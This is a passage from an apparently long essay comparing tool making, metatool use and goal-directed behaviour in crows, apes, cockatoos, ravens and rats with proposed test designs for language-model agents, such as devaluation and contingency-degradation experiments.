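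If making a hook were a requirement for agency, the test would also exclude almost every four-year-old, even though a child who pokes at the bucket with a straight pipe cleaner clearly wants the sticker inside it.

### Crows that join pieces together

von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018), in *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, included the kind of control that was missing from the first experiment with Betty. Eight crows learned to push food out of a box with a 15 cm stick. The researchers then replaced the sticks with pieces about 8 cm long, too short to reach the food, some of them solid and some hollow. Four of the crows pushed a solid piece into a hollow one and used the longer pole to get the food. They did this after four to six minutes of handling the pieces, and with between none and ten failed attempts at joining them. The other four kept poking at the food with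 pieces that were too short.

The successful birds might have joined pieces because they liked doing so, or because it had brought them food before. To check, the researchers put the food within reach of a single piece in half of the trials and out of reach in the other half. The birds inserted a joined tool first in 79.2% of trials when they needed a longer tool, and in 29.2% when they did not. All four birds showed the difference, but with 12 trials of each kind per bird, it was statistically significant for only two.

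The researchers then cut the pieces down to about 5 cm, so that even two together were too short. Mango, one of the three birds that took this test, built tools from three pieces and got the food with them in five trials. He also made some from four. The other two birds never combined more than two pieces.

New Caledonian crows habitually poke sticks into holes, so they could make a joined tool by accident. Von Bayern and colleagues doubt this explanation because the crows made one or a few slow, forceful insertions, unlike the rapid probing they use to look for food, and then carried the result to the box. A first success could still have been accidental, but that would not explain why the birds later joined pieces more often when the food was far away. They could, however, have learned during the experiment that they needed a joined tool to reach distant food.

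### What a test of tool making should require

These experiments suggest four criteria for tool making that would be evidence of more than a routine:

- **The maker notices the need without instruction.** Nobody tells it to make a tool, and it makes one more often when the available tools won't do.
- **The change fits the task.** Betty straightened some strips and bent others, and the orangutans made a steeper hook for a bucket that was harder to lift.
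- **The making comes before the use.** Cutting and colleagues also gave children a folded pipe cleaner that was too short to push a ball out of a tube until they straightened it. Pushing hard with the folded wire sometimes unfolded it, so it was not always clear whether a child had meant to make anything.
- **No practised routine explains it.** The routine can be inherited or learned. According to *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, captive crows that are skilled with sticks do not cut tools from pandanus leaves if they have never learned to, and young crows need a year or more to become as good at it as adults.

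No animal in these studies meets all four beyond doubt. Moneypenny comes closest on the last one, but after nine sessions with the apparatus she may have discovered the hook by trial and error.

### Systems that build their own tools

Early work on tool making by language models left the first criterion, noticing that a tool is missing, to the researchers. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023) used a powerful model to write each tool once and a cheaper model to use it many times. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this spread the cost of making the tool. The researchers designed this division between maker and user, so it is not evidence that either model met the first criterion.

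*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several later systems that write a new tool when they find a gap in their existing ones, test and revise it, and store it for other tasks. One of them, Test-Time Tool Evolution, breaks new programs into small parts so that more of the code can be reused. Two others, UCT and ToolLibGen, merge and delete tools as the collection grows.

*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) leaves more of the decision to the model. At each step, the model can reason, use an existing tool, or issue a "creation ticket", which starts a separate loop that writes the new tool and improves it over several rounds. Another process later sorts, merges and removes tools. The model chooses when to issue a ticket, which is closer to noticing a need. But the designers made tool making one of a few listed options, which prompts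 the model much as pliers laid next to Betty's wire would have prompted her.

In these systems, the surrounding software saves the tools, so keeping a tool may not show foresight as it might in an animal, which could be expecting to need the tool again. Keeping tools also has drawbacks. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) notes that irrelevant tools take up room in the prompt and give the model more alternatives to choose between. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns of a "ratchet" in which a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the library permanently. A system that prunes its library could remove such a tool, but it would need to judge tools by something other than usefulness.

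Developers also use AI to write tools for other AI systems. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Developers package these tools in small programs called servers. Stein found signs of AI help in 28% of the servers, which contained 36% of the tools. Among new servers, the share rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

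The signs include notes in a project's history that credit an AI system as co-author, configuration files for AI coding tools, and changes submitted from the accounts of known AI bots. Code that a developer pasted from a chatbot without mentioning it could leave none of these signs, so the true share may be higher. The signs also don't show how much of a tool the AI wrote. Stein separates tools that people conceive and AI helps to write from tools that AI conceives and writes, and treats the second kind as a future possibility. The growth to 62% is therefore good evidence that AI systems make a lot of tools, but it doesn't show how often they do so without being asked.

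### When writing code comes naturally

A crow uses different movements to bend a wire and to lift a bucket with it, and bending the wire brings no food by itself. A language model both makes and uses tools by generating text. If code is part of its ordinary output, making a tool may be no harder for it than using one, which would remove the main reason for treating toolmaking as special.

*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, offers some evidence for this objection. It describes agents that follow standard operating procedures and often write new code for the same steps on every request. These agents made tools by default, and using ready-made ones took extra engineering. The team had a separate tool-making system study the live environment, write a tool for each repeated step, and repair it using cases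 with known answers. The agents then called these tools and wrote code only when they had to.

Switching from making tools to using ready-made ones reduced the median response time by 42%, and making them was also less reliable. Neither result shows that making a tool requires a different ability, since a long program takes more time to generate than a short call and leaves more room for error. A direct test would give the same models matched tasks with and without a ready-made tool and compare how often they succeed. There appears to be no published comparison of this kind. Young children are far better at choosing a hook than at making one. If a model showed only a small gap, and the length of the code fully explained it, the objection that making a tool requires no different ability would be right.

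Even without that comparison, the objection weakens three of the four criteria. A script has to exist before anyone can run it, so making comes before use almost automatically. A program that fits its task shows that the model can program, and in the Amazon system the fit came partly from checking the program against the answers. The script may also be a practised routine, because the model's training may include thousands of similar scripts, and outsiders can rarely check whether it does. Betty's case took fourteen years to reopen because so few people had watched wild crows make tools. For most commercial models, the equivalent record is the training text, which the developer does not publish.

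Only the first criterion still discriminates, provided that the tester checks both whether the model makes a tool when it needs one and whether it refrains when it doesn't. How easily a model writes code doesn't affect whether it does so at the right times. That ease may even make the test more informative, because clumsiness could explain a crow's failure to make a needed tool but not a model's.

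A machine version could follow the crow experiment closely. Suppose a model has to answer questions about library catalogues. Some catalogues are in MARC, the format that the software-repair system described earlier wrote its own parser for, and others are ordinary spreadsheets. For each format, the model has a working reader function in half of the tasks and a reader that can't open the file in the other half. The instructions state that the answer is needed quickly but don't mention scripts.

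| | Reader works | Reader fails |
|---|---|---|
| **MARC file** | Use the reader | Write a parser |
| **Spreadsheet** | Use the reader | Write a parser |

A model that writes parsers because it needs them should write them in the right-hand column, where no working reader is available, whatever the format. A model that has only learned that programmers write parsers for strange files should write them for strange files along the top row, even when a working reader is available. The design would be useless with a prompt that encourages the model to create tools, as the software-repair system's prompt does, because that instruction could produce parsers in all four cells.

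As with the useless key, making an unnecessary tool means little when it takes little effort. The crows may have sometimes joined pieces when one was enough because joining them was easy. The tester could make each new script take several minutes to run and see whether the system stops making unneeded scripts before it stops making useful ones.

The tester would also have to check that the request for a parser came from the model rather than a rule in the harness. The systems that start making tools when they detect a gap may rely on such a rule.

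## Using one tool to get or make another

In metatool use, an animal uses one tool to get or make another, whereas Betty bent her wire with her beak. The first tool doesn't act on the food, so the animal may be thinking at least one step ahead. But ordinary learning can join separate habits into a sequence that looks planned, and researchers have argued for years over which explanation fits their animals' behavior.

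Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, sorted out the overlapping terms.

| | What the first tool does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Sequential use** | Fetches another tool | A crow pulls out a long stick with a short one |
| **Constructive use** | Shapes another tool | An early human chips a cutting edge with a stone |
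| **Composite use** | Becomes part of a larger tool | A chimpanzee levels a stone anvil by wedging another stone under it |
| **Tool set** | Acts on the food or its container | A chimpanzee pierces a termite mound with a stout stick, then fishes with a thin one |

Only the first three count as metatool use, because each tool in a tool set is used on the food or whatever holds it. In the best-known experiments, which test sequential use, the animal has a stick too short to reach the food but long enough to reach a longer stick. *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes* lists chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans and capuchin monkeys among the animals that have spontaneously used two tools this way.

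### A short stick and a long one

*Spontaneous Metatool Use by New Caledonian Crows* (Taylor, Hunt and colleagues, 2007) describes three demands of the task. The animal has to recognise that a tool can work on something other than food, resist poking at the food with the stick it already has, and treat getting the second tool as a subgoal before returning to the main goal.

Researchers put meat 15 cm deep in a hole, 1.75 m away from two boxes with barred fronts. One box held an 18 cm stick and the other a stone, both out of reach of a crow's beak, and a 5 cm stick lay in front of the boxes. Six of the seven crows first tried to pull out the long stick with the short one, and none tried the box with the stone first. Four crows got the meat on their first trial.

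Taylor and colleagues suggested that the crows had reasoned by analogy that if a stick can fetch food that is out of reach, it can also fetch another stick. The crows' training weakens this argument. Each had practised getting meat with the long stick and pulling the long stick out of a box by its protruding end, and had tried and failed to get the meat with the short stick. By the time of the test, they had learned that long sticks in boxes led to food and that short sticks in the hole did not.

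The researchers then swapped the two sticks, so that the crows could pick up the long one straight away. All six crows in this test still began by poking the long stick into the box, though usually only for a moment, and none took the short stick to the hole. Taylor and colleagues attributed the poking to habit and emphasised how quickly the crows corrected it. But a crow choosing each step to get the meat would have had little reason to go to the box.

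### Planning or chaining

Psychologists call joining separately learned acts "chaining". Robert Epstein and colleagues demonstrated it with pigeons. They taught the birds to push a box towards a green spot and, in separate sessions, to climb on a fixed box and peck a key that looked like a banana. When the box was away from the banana and there was no green spot, the pigeons pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Pigeons that had learned only some of these acts never solved the problem.

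Wimpenny and colleagues varied crows' training to see whether they needed to have learned every step of a tool sequence beforehand. In the first experiment, three crows had practised pulling tools out of tubes with their beaks, and three had seen only empty tubes. All three practised birds used one tool to fetch another on their first trials that required it. The other three got no food on such tasks in their first 20 trials. One of them learned later, and another had still not fetched a tool with a tool after 77 more trials. Betty, the wire bender, was the only bird to solve a version that needed three tools in a row, and she did so every time.

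The unpractised birds may have learned to ignore the tubes because they had never found anything in them. The researchers therefore built a new frame for a second experiment, in which the crows found food and stones during training but never tools. Two of the three crows used one tool to fetch another on the first trial that required it. One of them, Corbeau, had never taken part in a problem-solving experiment. Chaining can't easily explain his success, because he had not learned to get tools from the frame. All three birds went on to solve the three-tool version at least some of the time.

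The crows' choice of tools was less impressive. They went for tools more often when the food was farther away, and usually swapped shorter tools for longer ones, but often tried to reach the food with a tool that was still too short. After the first experiment, Wimpenny and colleagues wrote that the crows seemed to know when to extract another tool but not which one. When there was no food, the crows probed the food frame less often, but each still put an extracted tool into the empty frame at least once.

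The crow Pierre also found a solution that the researchers had not intended. On two of the three-tool trials in the first experiment, he failed to extract a tool with the stick provided, left the room and came back with a longer twig. He used it to pull out the longest tool, which reduced the problem to two tools. It seems unlikely that the training had taught him this sequence.

### Steps out of sight

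In those experiments the crows could see, or nearly see, what they needed next. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) used a wooden screen to hide each stage from the others in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*. In one task, the crow started with a stick. One compartment held a stone that the crow could reach with the stick, another held a useless second stick, and the food lay on a platform that collapsed when the crow dropped a stone on it. Of the 11 crows that started with this task, four reached the pass mark of 16 correct out of 20 with few errors, and another four passed after more practice.

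A crow could pass the first experiment by learning to go to the stone, without remembering what the stone was for. The second experiment therefore mixed in trials where the crow started with a stone and could use it directly to get the food from the platform. In these trials, the other compartments held only sticks, which were no use for getting the food. Four of eight crows passed, after 25 to 69 trials. Saturn, who had scored 20 out of 20 in the first experiment, failed.

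Gruber and colleagues' results are good evidence that some crows remember tools and apparatuses they can't see and use these memories to choose their first move. The researchers also call the results conclusive evidence that birds can plan several moves ahead while using tools, but the evidence for planning is weaker. The crows got food whenever they completed the sequence, and each of the three types of trial had one correct first move, so a crow with a good memory could have learned three separate rules. How the crows did on their first direct-route trial would be more informative than how many trials they took to pass.

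In a third experiment, both compartments held the same tool, but the crow's starting tool could release it from only one of them. Three crows scored 16 to 18 out of 20 when they started with a stick, which worked in a tube but not on a platform. They could have achieved these scores through a habit of taking sticks to tubes. When they started with a stone, none passed within 20 trials.

### Carrying both tools

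Tool sets raise a similar question about planning. In the northern Congo, chimpanzees make a hole in a termite mound with a short, rigid stick and then fish for termites with a long, flexible one. The primatologist Richard Byrne suggested in 2004 that they might be solving two unrelated problems, first a blocked mound and then an open one. He and colleagues who had watched the chimpanzees later rejected this explanation. The colleagues had seen them bring either both tools or only the fishing probe, depending on the state of the mound.

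Osuna-Mascaró, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible tool set transport in Goffin's cockatoos*, tested captive birds on a similar problem. A cashew lay in a box behind a membrane. The birds had to tear the membrane with a short, sharp tool and then knock the nut out with a long, flexible one. Seven of ten cockatoos solved it, two of them on their first trial, including Figaro, who needed 31 seconds.

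Five birds then had to climb or fly to the box with their tools. Sometimes the box had no membrane, so the long tool was enough. Three birds repeatedly carried both tools at once. Kiwi did so on 74% of trials that required both tools and 23% of trials that required only one. Pipin did so on 100% and 48%, and Figaro on 85% and 70%.

Kiwi's choices are the clearest evidence that a bird recognised in advance when it would need both tools. Figaro may have taken both because carrying an extra tool is easier than making a second flight for a missing one, or he may have done so out of habit. The birds could see the box throughout, so they didn't have to remember which kind it was.

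### Saving a tool for later

Other researchers have tested planning by making animals wait. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, trained bonobos and orangutans to get a reward from an apparatus with a particular tool. The researchers then blocked access to the apparatus and let the apes choose between that tool and three useless objects. The apes had to leave the room, and they could use what they had taken only when they returned, an hour later in one experiment and 14 hours later in another. The apes chose and brought back the right tool more often than they would have by chance.

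An ape might bring a tool back because the tool had become attractive through its association with food. Mulcahy and Call therefore rewarded two other apes for bringing the tool back but gave them nothing to use it on. These apes brought it on only 2 of 16 trials, which suggested to the researchers that the others had been planning to use theirs.

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, adapted the method for five ravens. The birds learned to open a box with a stone and to exchange a bottle cap for food. They then chose from a tray of objects 15 minutes before they could use one. They selected the bottle cap 143 times out of 144, and all eight first choices across the two tasks were correct. After a 17-hour delay, they selected and used the right object in about 90% of trials.

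The researchers also put a small piece of food on the tray. The ravens chose the stone or bottle cap over the food about 73% of the time when they had to wait 15 minutes for the better reward, and every time when there was no wait. Kabadayi and Osvath argued that if the ravens had valued the objects only for themselves, the delay would have made no difference.

Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf objected in 2017 that associative learning could explain the ravens' choices. Before the bartering test, each raven had exchanged the bottle cap for food 35 times and had learned that the other objects earned nothing, so it already knew the cap's value when it made its first choice. *Great apes can defer exchange* likewise acknowledges that apes in a similar study may have selected an object only because it had so often brought them food.

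### How value passes back along a chain

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both experiments to see how much associative learning could explain. His model stores the value *v* of each action in a given situation, and the value *w* of the situation itself. After every step, both move part of the way towards the value of whatever the step led to:

change in *v* = α(*u* + *w′* − *v*)

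change in *w* = α(*u* + *w′* − *w*)

Here *u* is the inborn value of the new situation (6 for good food and 0 for a stick), *w′* is its learned value, and α is the speed of learning, which Lind set at 0.2. Because of *w′*, getting a stick can become rewarding, just as a click becomes rewarding to an animal that has often heard one just before being fed.

Suppose a crow picks up a short stick, uses it to pull out a long stick, and uses the long stick to get food. For simplicity, assume that it completes this chain on every trial, that all learned values start at zero and that actions cost nothing. On the first trial, only the last step leads to anything of value, so holding the long stick becomes worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second trial, holding the short stick leads to holding the long one, which is now worth 1.2, so holding the short stick becomes worth 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. On the third trial,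 the short stick on the table becomes worth 0.2 × 0.24, or about 0.05.

| Learned value after | 1 trial | 2 trials | 3 trials | 10 trials | 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short stick on the table** | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.93 | 4.76 |
| **Short stick in the beak** | 0 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 3.75 | 5.58 |
| **Long stick in the beak** | 1.20 | 2.16 | 2.93 | 5.36 | 5.93 |

In the model, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. (Lind includes a setting for how much the animal explores, which he left at 1.) If the crow can also take a snack worth 2, it chooses the short stick 48% of the time after 10 trials and 94% of the time after 20. It then appears to have self-control, although it has never represented the food it will get later. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016)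 had already shown that a simulated animal could learn to wait in the same way.

Lind's simulated apes and ravens also chose the useful objects more often than chance. A version without *w* failed because value could not pass back to the object. The full model reproduced the ravens' perfect scores when there was no delay. Lind attributes these scores to food immediately following each correct choice, whereas in the other tests a correct choice brought nothing until after the wait. The birds could therefore have chosen differently in tests with and without a delay without judging how far away in time the reward was.

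The model did not fit the results perfectly. It underestimated the ravens' success with the stone and overestimated how often the apes with nothing to use their tool on would bring it back. Lind concludes only that associative learning can't be ruled out, but that is enough to show that these experiments did not establish planning.

The dispute is partly about definitions. *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018) defines flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal can't currently sense, in areas where it has no predisposition. Lind points out that his model meets this definition, even though it can't imagine an outcome. A stricter definition would require the animal to choose an action because of the outcome it expects.

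A better test changes which tool the animal will need. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* reports that three of four crows chose different objects depending on which apparatus they had seen the researchers set up earlier. A single stored value for each object can't explain this. An associative model could explain it if the memory of the apparatus counted as part of the situation, but the crows would then need to have learned a value for each combination of apparatus and object.

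### Finding and installing a library

Suppose a user gives a coding agent a file of sonar readings in an obscure format and asks for the average depth of the seabed. The agent searches for a library (a package of ready-made code) that can read the format, runs an installer to fetch it, and writes a program that uses it. The user gets the depth only when the program runs. Running the installer is sequential tool use because the agent uses one tool to fetch another. The program resembles a composite tool because the library is one of its parts.

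Most of the demands that make metatool use difficult for a crow don't apply to the model. It has no food in view to distract it, and it routinely uses tools on things that have no value in themselves. It also doesn't have to remember the goal or the subgoal without help, because the harness keeps resending the history.

A model's training text probably also includes many programming tutorials in which a command to install a library comes just before a program that uses it, so the extrapolation explanation applies to this chain too. Reward training might strengthen the habit by making the installations in successful attempts more likely. The model could then be like a raven that has already been rewarded for 35 exchanges, except that outsiders can't count the model's rewarded installations.

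### Why a longer chain is not better evidence

Wimpenny and colleagues argued that using three tools in the right order is more demanding than using two, partly because it is less likely to happen by chance. If a crow chose at random from five possible acts, it would get two in a row right once in 25 attempts and three in a row once in 125. These odds are evidence only against luck, not against a routine that somebody has trained or written.

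A programmer can put 200 commands in a script, and the computer will run them in order. Some ordinary installers also do a kind of planning. Given the name of one library, they identify the others it depends on and fetch any that are missing. Such an installer is still an instrument, because the person who ran it supplied the aim.

Current coding agents routinely carry out long chains of tool calls. This is evidence of reliability, since a system with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step would finish only 37% of 100-step chains. But a reliable routine would do equally well, so the number of steps can't be a threshold for agency.

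### Controls for a chain of tool calls

Testers can learn more from changing the chain than from its length. One control is to offer useless intermediate tools. In the sonar example, the agent might find two libraries with equally plausible names, only one of which can read the file. The tester could also include an empty file, like the crows' empty food frame, so that neither library is useful. Each installation should take long enough to matter, as with the detour to the useless key.

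Hiding a step is harder with a language model than with a crow. The model has access to everything in its prompt and may have no other record of anything the tester removes. The tester can instead separate choosing a tool from using it, as in the ape and raven experiments. For example, the agent might read a description of a file, install one of four libraries, and then lose its internet connection before it can open the file. The file's format should vary between runs so that no library is always the right choice.

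The tester can also provide a more direct way to find the depth partway through the task. When the agent has found the library but not yet installed it, the tester adds a spreadsheet of the same readings to the folder, and the next tool result lists it. If the agent wanted the library only to find the depth, it should now open the spreadsheet.

Lind's model shows why the first such occasion matters most. An experimenter could move the food within reach of the short stick for the crow that has completed its chain 20 times. If the crow treats this as the same situation as before, it values pulling out the long stick at 5.58 and using the short stick on the food at 0, so it will try the direct route only about once in 270 choices. Once the direct route has got it food, the value of that route will start to rise, and after enough practice the crow's choices will look like those of a crow that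 planned.

An agent could also switch to the spreadsheet because it habitually opens the newest file. In half of the runs, the spreadsheet should therefore contain readings from a different stretch of seabed, with a title that identifies the different location. In those runs, the agent should carry on and install the library.

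## Is the act done for its outcome?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers changed the means of getting a reward but kept the reward itself equally attractive. They turned the trap over, took away the hooked wire or hid the next stick. Such tests can show how an animal pursues a goal, but only if researchers assume that it has one. As long as meat is always available and the crows always want it, a crow that fetches long sticks to get meat may make the same choices as one that fetches them out of habit.

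The AI versions of these tests have the same gap. An agent that opens the spreadsheet instead of installing the sonar library might have carried on even if nobody needed the depth any more. Psychologists who study lever pressing in rats have worked on this problem for decades, mainly by changing the value of the result without changing the means of getting it.

### A belief and a desire

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that researchers should not explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires without experimental evidence for both. *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarises their criteria. The belief criterion requires evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion that it wants that outcome.

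Experiments with pigeons show why the belief that an act brings about its outcome needs its own test. A pigeon that has often seen a small light come on before food will peck at the light, as if to get the food. The experimenter then cancels the food whenever the bird pecks. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that stopped pecking, started again once food followed the light, and went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have discouraged it. Instead, the free food restored the pecking, which suggests that the bird was responding to the light as a signal.

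Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff thought Heyes and Dickinson's methods took too little account of animals' evolutionary history. Heyes and Dickinson replied that evolution can make behaviour look rational in an animal's usual surroundings even if no belief or desire lies behind it, so experimenters have to study situations where the usual connections fail. Training can likewise make a language model's behaviour look rational in familiar situations even if no belief or desire lies behind it.

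### Making the reward worthless

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal acts out of desire for the outcome. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the standard version. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then gives it pellets without the lever and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick, so it develops an aversion to the pellets. Control rats get the same pellets and injections on separate days and develop no aversion. Finally, all the rats can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive.

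Rats that have learned to dislike the pellets often press the lever less than control rats do. Pressing has never brought them a pellet they disliked, so they must be combining two things they learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are now bad. If they press as much as the controls even though they would refuse a pellet, psychologists call the pressing a habit.

The experimenter withholds pellets during the test because a rat that received them could learn directly that pressing now produces something unpleasant. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with and without the aversion pressed a similar amount in the test without pellets. When pressing produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. An experimenter who ran only the second test might have concluded that the rats had been pressing for the pellets all along.

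The result can depend on how the rat was trained. According to Bouton, rats that press a lever freely in long sessions can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses, but rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after about 1,054. In a later experiment, rats that earned a pellet during every tone formed a habit, but rats that earned one during only half the tones did not. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

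He also reports that a change of surroundings can make a habitual action goal-directed again. The result of a devaluation test therefore applies only to a particular action under particular conditions, and a rat with a lever-pressing habit is still an agent. Similarly, finding one habitual tool call in a language model would be little reason to classify the whole system as an instrument.

A negative result can also mean that the devaluation failed. In an example from Heyes and Dickinson, an experimenter expects rats to change how much they work for sugar solution when they are made thirsty instead of hungry. They do so only if they have already had a chance to consume the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, they apparently don't know what the solution is worth to a thirsty rat. The tester therefore needs separate evidence that the subject no longer values the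 outcome.

Devaluation can distinguish planning from the chained learning in Lind's model, which could imitate the apes and ravens that saved tools for later. Suppose a simulated crow has completed its chain of sticks 20 times, then eats the meat somewhere else and becomes ill. In the model, a stored value changes only when the crow takes the step it belongs to, so the illness doesn't lower the value of the short stick. On its first choice afterwards, the crow would still pick the stick over a snack worth 2 about 94% of the time, as often as before. A crow that picked up the stick to get the meat should take the snack instead.

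### Breaking the link between action and result

Contingency degradation tests the belief that the act produces the outcome. In the typical experiment described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then delivers the same food whether or not the rat presses. The food is as good as before, but pressing no longer affects whether the rat gets it, and the rat presses less.

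The study *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the usual measure of the link:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If a press brings food within a minute 60% of the time and food never comes otherwise, ΔP is 0.6. If food also arrives in 60% of the minutes without a press, ΔP is 0.

Free food might also reduce pressing by distracting the animal or filling it up. *Controlling one's world* describes a control for this in marmosets that had learned two actions, each producing a different juice. In one condition, the free juice was the same kind that the action earned, so the action became pointless. In the control condition, the free juice was the other kind. The researchers counted the marmosets as goal-directed if they responded less in the first condition than in the control.

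The two tests complement each other, and *Hierarchical Action Control* defines an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive to both changes. An animal that passed only the devaluation test might be avoiding anything it associates with a food it dislikes, without knowing what its action does.

### A worked example

Suppose a user is organising a conference in Oslo and a workshop in Lyon. She asks an agent to track hotel prices so that she can book rooms for both events. One function returns Oslo prices, another returns Lyon prices, and the agent calls them about equally often. Then, while sorting the user's mail, the agent reads that the workshop is cancelled. The message doesn't mention hotels. From then on, both functions return only "request received", so the agent can't learn anything from the results.

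*Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons*, a study of rats, uses an index that would also work here:

index = (valued − devalued) / (valued + devalued)

If the agent makes another 95 calls for Oslo and 10 for Lyon, the index is 85 / 105, or 0.81. An index of 1 would mean it had made no more calls for Lyon, and an index of 0 would mean the cancellation had made no difference.

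An index of 0.81 does not by itself show that the agent acts for the outcome, because the agent might have begun to favour Oslo for some other reason. The rat study dealt with this by repeating the test with the other reward devalued. The table shows the same check for two imaginary agents, with a fresh copy of each used when the Oslo conference is cancelled instead.

| | Oslo calls | Lyon calls | Index |
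|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A, Lyon cancelled** | 95 | 10 | 0.81 |
| **Agent A, Oslo cancelled** | 12 | 90 | 0.76 |
| **Agent B, Lyon cancelled** | 95 | 10 | 0.81 |
| **Agent B, Oslo cancelled** | 93 | 11 | −0.79 |

Agent A follows the events, while agent B favours Oslo whatever happens. The tester should report the number of calls as well, since 19 calls for Oslo and 2 for Lyon also give 0.81.

The wording of the request matters too. If the user had only said "check both cities every hour", an agent that kept checking Lyon might have been trying to do exactly what she asked. Her stated reason for wanting the prices makes it clearer that the Lyon prices have lost their value.

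In the contingency degradation test, both events would go ahead, but Lyon prices would start to arrive by email every hour whether or not the agent called the function. The agent should then stop calling the function for Lyon and continue calling it for Oslo. In a control run, the emails would contain Oslo prices, to keep the amount of extra text the same.

### No devaluation test of a tool-using animal

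No published experiment appears to have devalued the outcome of an animal's tool use and then tested the action without feedback. The experiment in which crows probed less often when the food frame was empty came fairly close, but the crows could see that the food was missing, and the researchers had not changed how much they wanted it.

Other studies have varied the quality of the reward. *Flexible decision-making relative to reward quality and tool functionality in Goffin cockatoos* (Laumer, Bugnyar and Auersperg, 2016) describes an experiment in which birds chose between food they could eat immediately and a tool that could get them other food. As a group, the cockatoos took account of the quality of the two foods and whether the tool would work. *Orangutans (Pongo abelii) make flexible decisions relative to reward quality* (Laumer, Auersperg and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in a test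 using the same method, the apes also made profitable choices when they had to select a tool over available food. *Decision-making flexibility in New Caledonian crows, young children and adult humans* (Miller, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) compares crows with people on a similar task.

These choices show that the value of the food matters to tool users. But each food kept its usual value, so an animal could succeed by choosing whichever object had the higher stored value, as in Lind's model. A devaluation test would change a food's value outside the tool task and then check whether the animal's tool use changed too.

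Researchers have the necessary methods but have applied them to different tasks. *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making* reports a devaluation test in which macaques filled up on one food and then chose between cues, without using tools. *Rats' (Rattus norvegicus) tool manipulation ability exceeds simple patterned behavior* found that some rats could move a rake sideways to reach food without practising that movement first. The researcher varied the food's position but not its value. The two methods could be combined by training such rats to rake in two foods, letting them fill up on one, and then giving them the rakes with the food out of sight.

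The best current evidence that animals act for outcomes comes mostly from lever pressing, which Beck did not count as tool use. Wild crows may well be goal-directed when they use tools, but their skill with tools is not the evidence for this.

### Devaluation for a machine

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation experiment for machines. They want to compare two explanations of compulsions. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder may keep responding for worthless outcomes because their goal-directed control is weak, or because their habits are too strong.

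In the proposed experiment, an agent learns which responses to different cues earn rewards. The researchers train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length, then devalue an outcome. They either set its reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so, or tell the agent the outcome is now worthless. The test gives no feedback. The table shows what each explanation predicts for an agent that keeps responding despite the devaluation.

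| | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of what each response earns | After silencing the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak goal-directed control** | Little difference | Impaired | Still ignores devaluation |
| **Excess habit** | Ignores devaluation only after long training | Intact | Responds to devaluation |

Schulz and Scheuber put most weight on the last column because simple tasks have many possible solutions, so behaviour alone reveals little. To silence the link, they would have to alter the network itself, which is possible only if they can separate its goal-directed and habitual parts. They haven't run the experiment. Long training also may not produce a habit, since they cite five failed attempts to create habits in healthy people that way.

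The two ways of devaluing the outcome test different things. Telling a language model that an outcome is worthless is close to telling it to stop, and the model may also stop because its training text makes that the likely continuation. To help rule this out, Schulz and Scheuber would include a "told copy" that reads a description of the training history but doesn't undergo the training. If the told copy behaves the same way as the trained model, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of training from the effect of reading about it.

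Setting the reward to zero without telling the agent is closer to the rat experiment, provided that the agent encounters the worthless outcome in a separate phase, without making the response that used to earn it. If it makes the response and gets nothing, it can simply learn that the response no longer earns a reward. The agent must also be able to learn during the separate phase. A commercial model with fixed weights learns only from its prompt, so the tester would have to put the evidence there, as in the example of the cancelled workshop.

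### Acting without a task

A more drastic change is to remove the goal. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) took situations from the middle of recorded runs and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The models still received their earlier actions, the current situation and the available options, along with instructions that allowed them to ask for clarification.

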